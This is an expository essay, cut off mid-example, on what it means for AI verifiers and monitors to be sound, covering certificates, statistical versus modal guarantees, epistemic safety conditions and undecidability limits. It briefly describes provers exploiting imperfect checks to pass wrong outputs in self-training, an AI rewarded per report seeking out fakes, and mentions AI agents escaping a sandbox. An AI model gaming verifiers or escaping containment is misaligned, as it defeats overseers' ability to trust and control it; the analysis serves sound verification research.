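# Guarantees of output correctness for AI verifiers and monitors

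## What it means to say that a verifier never passes a false output

AI systems produce more proofs, programs and answers than people can read, so their users leave much of the checking to other procedures. The evidence for most of these procedures is only a count of their errors on cases with known answers. For a few, there is a stronger claim that they cannot approve a false output. These include proof checkers, program verifiers, and routines that confirm a factorisation by multiplying two numbers.

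Whether a verifier ever passes a false output matters most when nobody checks the outputs afterwards. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (*Propose, Solve, Verify*, 2025) trained a code-writing language model on its own solutions, keeping only those that a program verifier accepted. They reasoned that a model in training can exploit an imperfect check, and that the wrong solutions that pass then corrupt the next round of training.

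An *output* is anything an AI system produces, treated as making a claim that is true or false, such as a theorem with its proof or a program offered as the solution to a stated problem. A *verifier* is a procedure that examines a finished output, with any supporting material, and then passes it, rejects it or abstains. The *prover* is the system that supplies the output and tries to get it passed. A *false pass* occurs when the verifier passes a false output.

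A *monitor* does a related job on a system that is still running, giving verdicts on the behaviour so far. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) writes these verdicts as true, false and "?", where "?" means that the behaviour observed so far is not enough to decide between true and false.

### Factoring 8051

Suppose a user asks an AI system to factor 8051, and the system answers 8051 = 83 × 97. The verifier multiplies 83 by 97 and passes the output because the product is 8051. It would reject the output if the product were different, and abstain if the output were not of the form N = a × b.

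Finding the factors takes more work than confirming them. Someone who tries the primes in turn fails twenty-two times before reaching 83. The lecture slides *Quadratic Sieve* give a quicker way, which is to notice that 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 + 7)(90 − 7), but they also note that spotting the two squares takes luck. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the AI system used the shortcut, searched, recalled the answer or guessed.

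No false claim of the form 8051 = a × b can pass this check. The check rejects 8051 = 81 × 99 because the product is 8019, and attaching a persuasive argument would not change the result.

A pass shows only that the equation is true. Multiplying 83 by 97 does not show that both are prime, although they are. The verifier would also pass 8051 = 1 × 8051 and 8050 = 70 × 115, in which no factor is prime. Nor does a pass show that 8051 was the right number to factor. If the user's number was 8501 and the AI system swapped two digits, the verifier passes a true equation about the wrong number. The exact statement that a verifier tests is its *specification*, which can differ from the claim that a person means.

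Factoring is a convenient case because the answer alone is enough to confirm it. Often the verifier needs something extra, a *certificate*, which is material supplied with the output that lets the verifier confirm it. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, illustrate the idea with greatest common divisors. Take the numbers 8051 and 8633, and suppose an AI system claims that the largest number dividing both is 97. Two divisions confirm that 97 goes into each, but they leave open whether something larger does too. So the system adds a certificate, the integers −15 and 14, and the verifier checks that

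97 = −15 × 8051 + 14 × 8633.

Any number that divides both 8051 and 8633 must divide the right-hand side, so it must divide 97 and cannot be larger than 97. This proves the claim without requiring us to know how the 97 was produced.

A verifier that checks certificates can reject a correct output. If the AI system had supplied −15 and 13, the sum would have been wrong and the verifier would have rejected the output, even though 97 is the correct answer. Alkassar and colleagues explain that a rejection means either that the output is incorrect or that the certificate fails to prove it correct. The guarantee discussed here concerns only outputs that pass.

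### The guarantee as a relation between sets

Let T be the set of true outputs and P the set of outputs that the verifier passes. *Soundness* is the inclusion

P ⊆ T,

which means that everything the verifier passes is true. *Completeness* is the reverse inclusion, T ⊆ P, usually restricted to the kinds of claim that the verifier can handle. Wilf and colleagues write the same pair of inclusions for programs. They count a verifier as sound for a given problem if every program it accepts is an acceptable solution to that problem, and as sound without qualification only if this holds for every problem. One wrong program on one problem is enough to make a verifier unsound. Verus, the verifier they use for programs in the language Rust, is sound but not complete: some correct programs fail until their author adds annotations that help the proof along.

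Soundness alone is easy to get. A verifier that passes nothing is sound, because its P is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. Similarly, Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, notes that a system that can answer yes, no or abstain never gives a false answer if it always abstains, so the substantive question is how many inputs it can answer.

Three terms help with that question. The *scope* of a verifier is the kinds of claim it is able to pass at all. Its *coverage* is the share of a stated set of outputs that it passes, and its *true-pass rate* is the share of the true outputs in that set that it passes. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs about arithmetic. Sixty are factorisations, of which 45 are true, and forty are statements that some number is prime, of which 30 are true. The multiplying verifier passes 45 outputs, rejects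 15 and abstains on the forty statements about primes, which lie outside its scope. Its coverage is 45 per cent. Its true-pass rate is 45 out of 75, or 60 per cent. Within its scope it is complete, yet the 30 true statements about primes get exactly the same verdict as the 10 false ones. (Imamura uses "cover" more broadly. There a definite answer of either kind counts, so the verifier would cover all sixty factorisations.)

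### Three strengths of claim

Someone who praises a verifier for never passing a false output may mean any of three things, and they are far apart.

The weakest meaning is that no false pass has occurred so far. An example from Wilf and colleagues shows how little this can guarantee. A program must tell whether a whole number is prime, and the only test is whether it answers "true" for 3. A program that answers "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else passes this test but is wrong. The test may have no false passes on record until someone submits such a program, but it is still unsound, because a sound test would reject every wrong program, including those nobody has submitted yet.

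A stronger, statistical claim is that false passes are rare on a stated distribution of cases. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that bounds, with high probability, the error rate on the cases a system chooses to answer, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled data. This is good enough for many purposes, but an average can hide a cluster of failures. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model acting as judge may confidently favour wrong answers on an identifiable subset of cases, even if its scores are well calibrated on average. Setting aside uncertain cases does not remove these errors, because the judge is confident when it makes them. A prover that gains from passes has an incentive to produce outputs from that subset, and once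 it does, the cases that arrive no longer follow the stated distribution.

The strongest claim is the *modal guarantee* that a false pass cannot occur, whatever the output and whoever made it. Establishing this requires an argument and cannot be done by counting errors. For the multiplying verifier, the argument is that it passes N = a × b only when the product of a and b equals N, which is the claim being checked. This argument does not depend on how often errors occur or whether the prover is honest.

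A modal guarantee may still include a probability. Suppose an AI system claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is a third matrix C, where all entries are 0 or 1 and the arithmetic is modulo 2. The verifier draws a random column v of zeros and ones, compares A(Bv) with Cv, and repeats the test with a fresh v. It passes the claim only if both comparisons agree. If C is wrong, the difference between AB and C has at least one row containing a 1. Multiplying that row by v gives a non-zero result, which exposes the error, for exactly half of all possible columns v. A wrong product therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/2 and both with probability at most 1/4, the bound given in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*.

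This is not a statistical claim in the earlier sense. The 1/4 holds for each wrong C separately, including one that an adversary picked with full knowledge of the method, because the chance lies in the verifier's own random draw and not in which matrices happen to turn up. Zhang and colleagues draw the same line. They want the probability of accepting a false claim to stay below a chosen level for each false claim and every strategy of the prover, with no averaging over tasks. (The bound limits how often wrong products pass, which is a different quantity from the probability that a product is wrong once it has passed.)

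### What "cannot" ranges over

"Cannot" always ranges over something, and a guarantee is incomplete until someone has named the range.

The claim that a verifier never passes a false output applies to some range of outputs. Suppose a programmer writes the multiplying verifier with 32-bit arithmetic for non-negative whole numbers, so the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2³², or 4,294,967,296. The product 9 × 477,219,483 is 4,294,975,347, which leaves a remainder of 8051, so the verifier passes the false claim that 8051 = 9 × 477,219,483. A user who only factored small numbers could run the program for years without a false pass. The modal guarantee also holds for claims whose real product is below 2³², but it fails once the product reaches 2³².

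The claim that a verifier never passes a false output also applies across provers. The multiplying verifier ignores where an equation came from, so its guarantee covers every prover that cannot tamper with the verifier. Zhang and colleagues likewise allow the prover unlimited computing power and give the verifier no access to the model's internals. Other guarantees are narrower. Some methods calibrate an evaluator's scores on labelled examples so that the scores can serve as evidence. Zhang and colleagues observe that such a guarantee depends on how well those examples represent the cases met in deployment.

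A guarantee can also depend on conditions. The checkers that Alkassar and colleagues describe come with a guarantee only when the input meets a stated precondition. For greatest common divisors, the two numbers must be non-negative integers and not both zero. On any other input, the checker may do anything, including run forever. For program verifiers, Wilf and colleagues qualify the guarantee with "up to the trusted computing base", meaning the software and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

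A monitor's guarantee often depends on a model of the system. One of Bollig's examples is a system that repeats the same uneventful step for a while, then undergoes exactly one event, either an error or something harmless, and then repeats the uneventful step forever. A monitor judges whether the run is free of errors. It gives "?" until the event occurs, then false if the event is an error and true if it is harmless. The verdict of true covers an endless future after only one event, and it is justified only because the model rules out an error after the harmless event. If the real system departs from the model, the guarantee no longer applies.

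Stated in full, the factoring verifier's guarantee is roughly that a program that multiplies exactly and runs as written passes N = a × b only if the equation is true, whatever the size of the integers and whichever system proposed them. If the statement omits any of these conditions, a reader can't tell whether a given false pass would refute the guarantee or fall outside it.

### Conflicting uses of "soundness"

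Writers on verifiers mostly agree about the two inclusions. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, equates soundness with no false positives and completeness with no false negatives, and allows a "don't know" state for true properties that the verifier cannot prove. Readers can seriously misread work on program specifications.

A formal specification of a program typically has a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that returns the largest element of an array, with the postcondition that the result is at least as large as every element. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], this postcondition accepts the correct answer, 5, but also accepts 100. *SpecRL* calls the postcondition sound because everything the program does satisfies it,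 and incomplete because it also accepts results the program could never produce. By this definition, even the empty postcondition "true" is sound. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound only if it accepts only what the informal problem statement accepts, so under its definition a postcondition that accepts 100 is unsound.

Other papers use "sound" in both senses. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, and *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) use it as Huang and colleagues do, for specifications that do not rule out correct behaviour, although they compare the specification with what the user intended rather than with an existing program. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, apply the word to postconditions in the same sense as Agarwal and colleagues. The difference seems to come from what each group takes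 a specification to be. As a description of a program, "at least as large as every element" is true, and in that sense sound, but as a filter on outputs it is faulty because it lets 100 through.

Papers disagree about how to label a precondition that accepts invalid inputs. *VERINA* (2025) calls it *incomplete*, although it calls a postcondition that accepts wrong outputs *unsound*. The definitions of Wang and colleagues lead to the same labels, because a precondition that admits more inputs requires the program to be right on more inputs, which makes the whole specification stricter. Agarwal and colleagues judge the precondition by itself, so they call one that accepts invalid inputs *unsound*.

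From here on, "soundness" and "completeness" describe only verifiers, in the sense of the two inclusions. A specification is *too weak* if it admits wrong behaviour and *too strong* if it excludes correct behaviour, even where a paper uses a different term.

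## When the guarantee tells us something about an output

If a sound verifier passes an output, the output is true. How much a user learns from the pass depends on what the user already knew and on what else the verifier would have passed, and with some sound verifiers the user learns nothing.

### Sound verifiers that add nothing

Users learn nothing from a verifier that never passes an output, and they may learn hardly more from one that passes many. Suppose a mathematician proves fifty theorems by hand, saves them in a file, and writes a verifier that passes an output only if it matches a line in the file. This verifier is sound, but she learns nothing new when it passes one of her theorems, and it abstains on every new theorem that an AI system finds.

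The same list may still inform someone else. For example, a reader who doesn't know whether 8053 is prime can look it up in a printed table of primes. But someone has to check each entry before adding it to the list, so the list saves no work in checking new outputs. The multiplying verifier passes true equations that nobody has looked at before, and one short argument for its soundness covers them all.

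A guarantee is also empty if its range contains no false outputs, because any procedure would then satisfy it. For example, a program that passes everything is sound over equations of the form n = n. It is also sound over "outputs that happen to be correct", a range that someone could write into a guarantee without noticing that it makes the guarantee true by definition.

### A coin toss that passes a theorem

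In mathematics, a guarantee can be empty in a way that is easier to miss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. A verifier could work the same way, receiving both equations from an AI system and passing the multiplication on heads and the division on tails. If the coin lands heads, the verifier passes a true equation, and 42 × 17 could not have equalled anything other than 714. It is then correct to say that the passed output could not have been false, even though the verifier did not check it.

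The same words apply to any theorem, however the verifier came to pass it, because they concern only whether that particular output could have been false. A user wants to know whether the procedure would have let a falsehood through, so the informative claim is that anything the verifier might have passed would have been true. The coin fails this test because on tails it would have passed the division, which is wrong because the correct answer is about 47.8.

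Philosophers met this difficulty while trying to explain how knowledge differs from a lucky guess. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement from a book of 1981, proposed that someone who truly believes a statement p knows it only if two further conditionals hold:

- If p were not true, the person would not believe it.
- If p were true, the person would believe it.

When both hold, the belief "tracks the truth", in Nozick's phrase. Later writers called the conditional about p being false *sensitivity*. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, illustrate it with Sam, who looks at Big Ben at three o'clock and believes that it is three o'clock. Unknown to him, the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief is true but not sensitive, since he would still have believed it was three o'clock if he had walked past at 2:55.

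Sensitivity is the part of Nozick's account that resembles soundness. The conditional about p being true is closer to completeness, and a verifier can violate it without ever accepting anything false. For example, the checker for greatest common divisors violates the conditional when it rejects a correct answer because the certificate is faulty.

Several later philosophers preferred a condition called *safety*, which holds when a person could not easily have believed the statement falsely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three versions. In Sosa's, if the person were to believe the statement, it would be true. Williamson holds that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Pritchard requires the belief to be true in all the closest possible situations but only in most of those slightly further off. A modal guarantee does not allow the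 exceptions that Pritchard's version does, so Sosa's and Williamson's versions are closer to it.

Neither sensitivity nor safety can identify a lucky belief in a theorem. In another of Roland and Cogburn's examples, an accident has damaged Sam's calculator so that it labels every number prime. Sam enters a random number, 131,071, which happens to be prime, and believes the calculator's label.

Sam's belief is sensitive if he would not have believed that 131,071 was prime had it not been prime. On David Lewis's standard account, a conditional like this is true if the "then" part holds in the possible situations most like the actual one in which the "if" part holds. There is no possible situation in which 131,071 is not prime, so the conditional counts as true by default. Sam's belief is safe if the number is prime in the situations in which he believes it is, and it is, because it is prime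 in every possible situation. His belief would therefore pass both tests whatever calculator he used.

Yet the calculator gave Sam no information. Of the whole numbers from 1 to 131,071, 12,251 are prime, or about 9.3 per cent. If he picks one at random, the probability that it is prime is about 9.3 per cent both before he presses the button and after he reads the answer.

Williamson and Pritchard both respond by assessing the method that produced the belief. Williamson points out that the method could just as easily have produced a false belief about something else, and Pritchard would consider whatever belief the process produces, not only the one it did produce. If Sam had entered 131,072, he would have believed that an even number is prime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a move from local reliability, which concerns one proposition, to global reliability, which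 concerns everything the method delivers. Soundness is already global in this sense, because P ⊆ T covers every output that the verifier passes.

### Claims about the world

Varying the output is enough for arithmetic, where the true equations are the same in all circumstances, but not for claims that are true at one time or place and false at another. Suppose a verifier checks outputs of the form "it is h o'clock" against a clock that has stopped at three. At three o'clock, it passes "it is three o'clock" and rejects the other eleven hours, so it is both sound and complete over the outputs that the AI system could have submitted at that moment. At four o'clock, it still passes "it is three o'clock", which is now false.

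A guarantee for claims of this sort must cover a range of circumstances as well as a range of outputs. Let W be the set of circumstances that the guarantee covers. For each w in W, let T(w) be the outputs that are true in w, and P(w) the outputs that the verifier passes in w. The guarantee is then

P(w) ⊆ T(w) for every w in W.

For arithmetic, T(w) never changes, so circumstances matter only if they affect how the verifier runs. For the time of day, T(w) changes every hour but the stopped clock's P(w) stays the same, so the inclusion fails for almost every w. A monitor that relies on a model of the system it watches has a guarantee of this kind, where W is the set of runs that the model allows.

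How wide W should be depends on where the verifier will operate. Nozick discusses the case of Henry, a driver who correctly identifies a barn in a field. If the surrounding countryside is full of papier-mâché facsimiles that Henry can't tell from barns, he does not know that he is looking at a barn. If the only facsimiles are in another country, he may well know. Suppose a verifier passes "there is a barn in this field" whenever a photograph of the field shows something with the front of a barn. In a district where everything with such a front is a barn, the verifier cannot pass a false output, so its makers could issue a true guarantee for that district. The guarantee would no longer hold once somebody put up a facsimile there, even though the verifier had not changed.

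Philosophers usually consider only possible situations "close" to the actual one, and they leave closeness vague. Williamson also accepts some circularity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that whether a case is similar enough to count depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. This does little harm to his account, because he is describing the structure of knowledge and not offering a test for it. Someone deciding whether to rely on a verifier does need a test, and a circular one would be useless to them, so a guarantee has to state its W explicitly.

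Closeness is also a poor guide when the prover gains from passes, for the same reason an average error rate is. An ordinary driver will rarely meet a facsimile barn, but an AI system rewarded for each barn it reports has a reason to search for facsimiles or have some built.

Over a fixed range of cases, "everything the verifier passes is true" and "the verifier passes nothing false" are equivalent. Sensitivity and safety resemble these two statements, but each can hold without the other because they concern different nearby cases. Sensitivity depends on the nearest case in which the claim is false, and safety on the nearby cases in which the person believes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Alvin Goldman's example of Mary, whose unreliable thermometer happens to show her temperature correctly as 38°C. In the nearest situation in which her temperature is something else, her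 son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. It is still unsafe, because in another nearby situation she reads the thermometer and is wrong.

Someone testing a verifier can read too much into a single abstention. If the verifier abstains on the most obvious false output, the tester has learned about only that case, and the verifier may have abstained for a reason unrelated to the falsehood, such as a time limit that cut the check short.

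### What counts as the same procedure

We can ask what a procedure would have passed only once we know which procedure we mean. In a well-known example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was well, so she would have believed it anyway. She still knows that he is well, because she can see him. In the fuller version of his account, Nozick dealt with this case by holding the method fixed and asking what she would have believed by looking.

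Verification software can have the same structure. Suppose a program sends each output to a proof checker and, if the checker runs out of time, has a language model judge the output instead. A pass from the proof checker may carry a modal guarantee, but a pass from the language model carries none. If the program reports both as "passed", the user cannot hold the method fixed, and the guarantee for the combined procedure is only as good as the language model's judgments.

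Holding the method fixed is harder when several descriptions fit the same event. Conee and Feldman (1998) raised this problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* against the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The sequence of light, nerve signals and resulting belief happens only once, so it has no error rate. Only a type of process can be reliable, and this sequence belongs to countless types, including vision, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). Vision is fairly reliable, judging maples by their leaves is more reliable, and identifying trees behind solid objects mostly fails. Conee and Feldman argue that the theory has no implications about whether Smith's belief is justified unless it specifies which type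 counts.

Making the type narrower doesn't solve the problem. PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* places the belief that one is looking at a computer under three increasingly narrow types: visual perception, visual perception in favourable conditions, and visual perception in favourable conditions at this very place and time. If the narrowest type contains only one belief and that belief is true, the type's record is perfect. The belief would then be "impeccably justified", as the summary on PhilArchive puts it, which plainly makes justification too easy to achieve.

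The same manoeuvre is possible with a verifier's pass, since anyone who wants the verifier to look sound can choose how to describe the pass after seeing the result. Consider the multiplying program that keeps only the remainder after division by 2³², and suppose it passes 8051 = 83 × 97. The pass can be described as a run of the program, and some runs of the program produce false passes. It can also be described as a run on two factors below 65,536, and such runs never produce a false pass because the product is always below 2³². Or it can be described as a run on this particular equation, and runs of that type never produce a false pass because the equation is true.

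Conee and Feldman set three conditions for an acceptable answer. A general principle must select the type, so that nobody picks types case by case to get the desired verdict. The resulting verdicts must be plausible. And the verdict must not be built into the type, as it would be if the only types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". They think the prospects of meeting all three are "worse than bleak". According to the summary on PhilArchive, there is no agreement on any of the answers proposed since.

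Issuing a guarantee is easier than defending the theory that Conee and Feldman attack, which needs exactly one correct type for every belief. A verifier's maker can state one range and others can state theirs, and all the resulting guarantees may be true of the same pass. The maker must still fix the range by a rule before seeing the outputs, and a user must be able to tell whether an output falls within the range without first knowing whether it is true. "Both factors are below 65,536" meets these requirements because anyone can check it by reading the equation, while "the equations that the program multiplies correctly" fails because a user would first have to know whether the equation is true.

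An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why it is important that users can tell whether a guarantee covers their case. Williamson divides methods so finely that judging a woman to be married from her wedding ring is one method if she reliably wears her ring and a different method if she does not. Suppose a verifier passes "she is married" whenever it detects a ring, and is guaranteed correct for women who wear a wedding ring only while married. The guarantee would be true, but useless to anyone who cannot tell which women those are.

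Roland and Cogburn object that the repair Williamson and Pritchard propose depends on what counts as part of a method. In their example, a benevolent demon makes sure that Sam's broken calculator shows only correct answers. Sam's method could not then easily lead him to a false belief about any number, so his belief counts as safe even when we assess the method. They conclude that safety theorists need an account of methods that excludes such strange arrangements but still admits ordinary cases of knowledge. Safety theorists cannot easily reply that the demon is not part of Sam's method, because they generally agree that facts outside a person's head help to determine which method he is using. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that a later version of Pritchard's condition, tied to the basis of the belief, has the same problem with necessary truths, and that requiring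 the belief to come from the person's own abilities does not help.

The demon is less of a puzzle for verifiers. The calculator alone labels every number prime, but with the demon it never gives a false answer. A guarantee for the pair is both true and informative, as long as it includes the condition that the demon keeps working. Many real systems resemble the pair, with one program correcting the errors of another. The guarantee doesn't have to settle whether users who rely on such systems have knowledge in the philosophers' sense. Whether they have good reason to think the demon is there is part of the broader question of whether the verifier is sound.

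### How much a verdict changes the probability

Elementary probability gives a measure of what a user learns. Take a stated set of N outputs. Let p be the share that are true, c the true-pass rate, and e the *false-pass rate*, which is the share of the false outputs that the verifier passes. The set contains pN true outputs, of which the verifier passes pcN. It contains (1 − p)N false ones, of which the verifier passes (1 − p)eN. Coverage is therefore pc + (1 − p)e, and for an output drawn at random from the set,

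P(true given pass) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)e).

Dividing the chance that a passed output is true by the chance that it is false gives the odds:

odds after a pass = [p / (1 − p)] × [c / e].

The user starts with odds of p to (1 − p), and a pass multiplies them by c/e. Since p is the same for every verifier applied to the set, c/e measures what a particular verifier contributes. A verifier that passes outputs on a coin toss has c = e = 1/2, so the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of Sam's calculator, which has c = e = 1. When e = 0 and c is above 0, the probability after a pass is 1, however small p and c are. When both c and e are 0, the verifier never passes anything, and the formula gives 0/0.

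The outputs that don't pass include p(1 − c)N true ones. If e = 0, they also include all the false ones, and they number (1 − pc)N in total, so

P(true given no pass) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

This is 0 when c = 1, because everything true has passed. It is p when c = 0, so failing to pass gives no information about whether the output is true.

Suppose a sound verifier with p = 0.6 and c = 0.3 checks 1,000 outputs. It passes 180 of the 600 true outputs, which gives a coverage of 18 per cent, and a user can accept all 180. The 820 outputs that do not pass include 420 true ones and 400 false ones, so failing to pass lowers the probability that an output is true only from 0.60 to about 0.51. A user who discarded all 820 would lose more true outputs than false ones.

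Now suppose true outputs are rare and the verifier is very good but not sound, with p = 0.01, c = 0.5 and e = 0.001. Out of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are true, and the verifier passes 500 of them. It also passes 99 of the 99,000 false outputs. A passed output is therefore true with probability 500/599, or about 0.83. Roughly one in six passed outputs is false, even though the verifier rejects 999 of every 1,000 false outputs. To raise this probability to 0.99, e would have to fall to about one in 20,000.

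| Verifier | p | c | e | Coverage | P(true given pass) | P(true given no pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sound, with a low true-pass rate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 18% | 1 | 0.51 |
| Rare false passes, many true outputs | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 30% | 0.999 | 0.43 |
| Rare false passes, few true outputs | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.83 | 0.005 |

The two verifiers with rare false passes have the same error rates and differ only in the outputs they receive. To judge how far to trust a pass, a user therefore needs some idea of p as well as a statistical claim about errors. If e really is 0, the user can trust a pass without any idea of p, but still needs one to judge an output that did not pass.

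Modal guarantees that include a probability behave like statistical claims in this respect. The test that multiplies matrices by two random columns passes every correct product and passes any wrong one with probability at most 1/4. If only 1 per cent of the submitted products are correct, the formula guarantees only that a passed product is correct with probability at least about 4 per cent. With twenty random columns, e is at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and a pass raises the probability that a product is correct from 1 per cent to at least 99.99 per cent.

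The risk from a small false-pass rate also builds up over many attempts. Williamson uses a similar fact to argue that safety means no risk, not just a small one. In his example, as reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else is safe from being shot, whereas small risks from each of them can add up to a large one. If an AI system submits 1,000 different false outputs to a verifier with e = 0.001, and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With e = 0, the chance is zero however many outputs the system submits.

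In these formulas, p is the share of true outputs in the set from which the output came. It is not the chance that a given theorem might have been false, because a theorem is true in all circumstances. The same output may belong to many sets, so the generality problem arises again in the choice of a reference set.

The choice can change the answer substantially. In the earlier coverage example, three quarters of the 60 factorisations and three quarters of the 40 statements about primes are true. Over all 100 outputs, p is 0.75 and c is 0.6, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.55 that an unpassed output is true. But the probability is 0 for an unpassed factorisation, because every factorisation that failed to pass is false. For a statement about primes it is still 0.75, because these statements lie outside the verifier's scope. Users can tell the two cases apart if the verifier reports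 rejections and abstentions separately instead of labelling both "not passed".

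## Which claims a sound verifier can pass

The multiplying verifier abstains on statements about primes only because its maker left out a primality test, which a programmer could add. For some kinds of claim, though, every sound verifier fails to pass some true ones, no matter how much its makers add to it.

### One instance or all of them

An example program has two buttons and stores a whole number x, which starts at 1. Button D doubles x, button S subtracts 3 from it, and the user may press them in any order, any number of times. The program fails if x ever becomes 0.

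The opposite claims "this program can fail" and "no sequence of presses makes it fail" need different evidence. A sequence that leads to 0 proves the first claim, and a verifier only has to replay the presses to check it. Checking a single sequence can't prove the second claim, because infinitely many others remain.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses logicians' labels for the two kinds of claim. Its definitions start from a check that takes a problem a and a candidate answer w and always finishes with a yes or a no. A *Σ₁* ("sigma-one") claim has the form "some w passes the check", and any w that passes is a *witness* for it. A *Π₁* ("pi-one") claim has the form "every w passes" or "every w fails". The letters come from an older notation that wrote "some" as a sum and "every" as a product.

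"This theorem has a proof" is a Σ₁ claim, and its witness is a text that the proof checker accepts. "This program halts" is also Σ₁, and its witness is the finished run. The negations of these claims, "no proof exists" and "this program runs forever", are Π₁.

### Two million tests and a three-line proof

Suppose a tester tries all 2,097,150 sequences of up to 20 presses, and none reaches 0. The claim about all sequences is still open, because it depends on how the program stores numbers, which the tests don't reveal. If the program handles whole numbers of any size, it never fails. If it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2³², pressing D 32 times takes x from 1 to 2³², which leaves a remainder of 0. No shorter sequence fails, so both versions pass every test. Kang and Kim cite computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing can show that bugs are present but never that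 they are absent.

A finite proof can cover every sequence by means of an *invariant*, a property of the program's state that meets three conditions. For the version with whole numbers of any size, the property "x is not divisible by 3" is an invariant:

1. It holds at the start, because 1 is not divisible by 3.
2. No step destroys it. If x is not divisible by 3, then neither 2x nor x − 3 is.
3. It excludes failure, because 0 is divisible by 3.

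The first two conditions imply that the property holds after one press, therefore after two, and so on. The third then implies that x is never 0. Each condition concerns a single state or a single step, so a verifier can check all three from the program's text without running it.

The second condition fails for the 32-bit version because 2,147,483,648 is not divisible by 3, but doubling it gives 0, which is. A verifier that checks the conditions would reject the invariant for this version, even if nobody had thought of pressing D 32 times.

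Finding an invariant can be harder than checking one. The obvious candidate, "x is not 0", is always true of the exact program, but it fails the second condition because a state with x = 3 would step to 0. The program never reaches 3, but the verifier checks only single steps, so it can't use that fact. It will therefore reject a true claim if an AI system offers "x is not 0" as the invariant, but pass the claim if the system offers "x is not divisible by 3". The invariant is a certificate, like the two integers that prove a greatest common divisor.

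A sound verifier can pass a claim about all instances if somebody supplies a proof, and the statement that a proof exists is a Σ₁ claim. Kang and Kim add that the formal system for the proof must be fixed before anyone chooses the claim, since otherwise a prover could adopt a system that has the claim as an axiom. Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem implies that some true Π₁ claims have no proof in a given system, so a sound verifier that accepts only proofs in that system cannot pass them.

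### What a better proposer changes

Many AI systems run a loop in which a trained model proposes candidates and a checker tests each one. Kang and Kim ask whether a good enough proposer could remove these limits on the checker. In their model, the proposer supplies candidates for a problem one at a time, up to a budget that may depend on the problem. The loop returns "yes" as soon as a candidate passes, and "no" if the budget runs out.

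A "yes" is always right, because the loop has found a witness. How often a "no" is wrong depends on whether the question is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure correctly answers yes or no for every problem of that kind. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that halting is undecidable, so no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts.

Kang and Kim prove that if the question is undecidable, the loop wrongly answers "no" on infinitely many problems. If it were wrong on only finitely many, someone could list those problems in a table, answer "yes" for anything in the table, and use the loop for everything else. This procedure would always be right, which contradicts undecidability. The proof assumes only that the proposer and the budget are computable and always return a result, so it applies both to a proposer that tries candidates in numerical order and to a model trained on every proof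 ever written.

Even without a budget, the loop can't establish a "no". If the proposer eventually tries every candidate, the loop finds a witness whenever one exists, but it runs forever when none does. An observer can't tell whether there is no witness or the search hasn't reached one yet.

Whether a program can fail is also undecidable. For any program M that cannot change x, a second program that runs M and then sets x to 0 fails exactly when M halts. A procedure that could always tell whether a program can fail would therefore solve the halting problem.

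Some questions remain undecidable even for a much more powerful machine. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a machine with a *halting oracle*, an imagined device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. Turing's argument for ordinary programs also applies here, so the machine cannot always decide whether a machine with the same oracle halts.

A better proposer finds more witnesses within a given budget, so it raises the true-pass rate. Under the theorem, the missed problems are infinite in number, but they could be any share of the problems that people submit. The harm from a wrong "no" also varies. Kang and Kim observe that in mathematics a failed search wastes only the effort, since nobody treats it as proof that a theorem is unprovable. In security, a defender may go on relying on a system because no one has broken it yet, as with the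 sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

### A program that does the opposite of what the verifier predicts

Turing's argument has a version that applies directly to AI systems that people trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system A that reads a program and answers "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know". They define three properties:

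- A is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. This extends soundness to rejections, because "does not halt" must be true as well.
- A is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons.
- A has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system has all three. The simplest version of the argument assumes that A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. It uses a program G, which consults A about itself:

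```
1  Ask A whether G halts.
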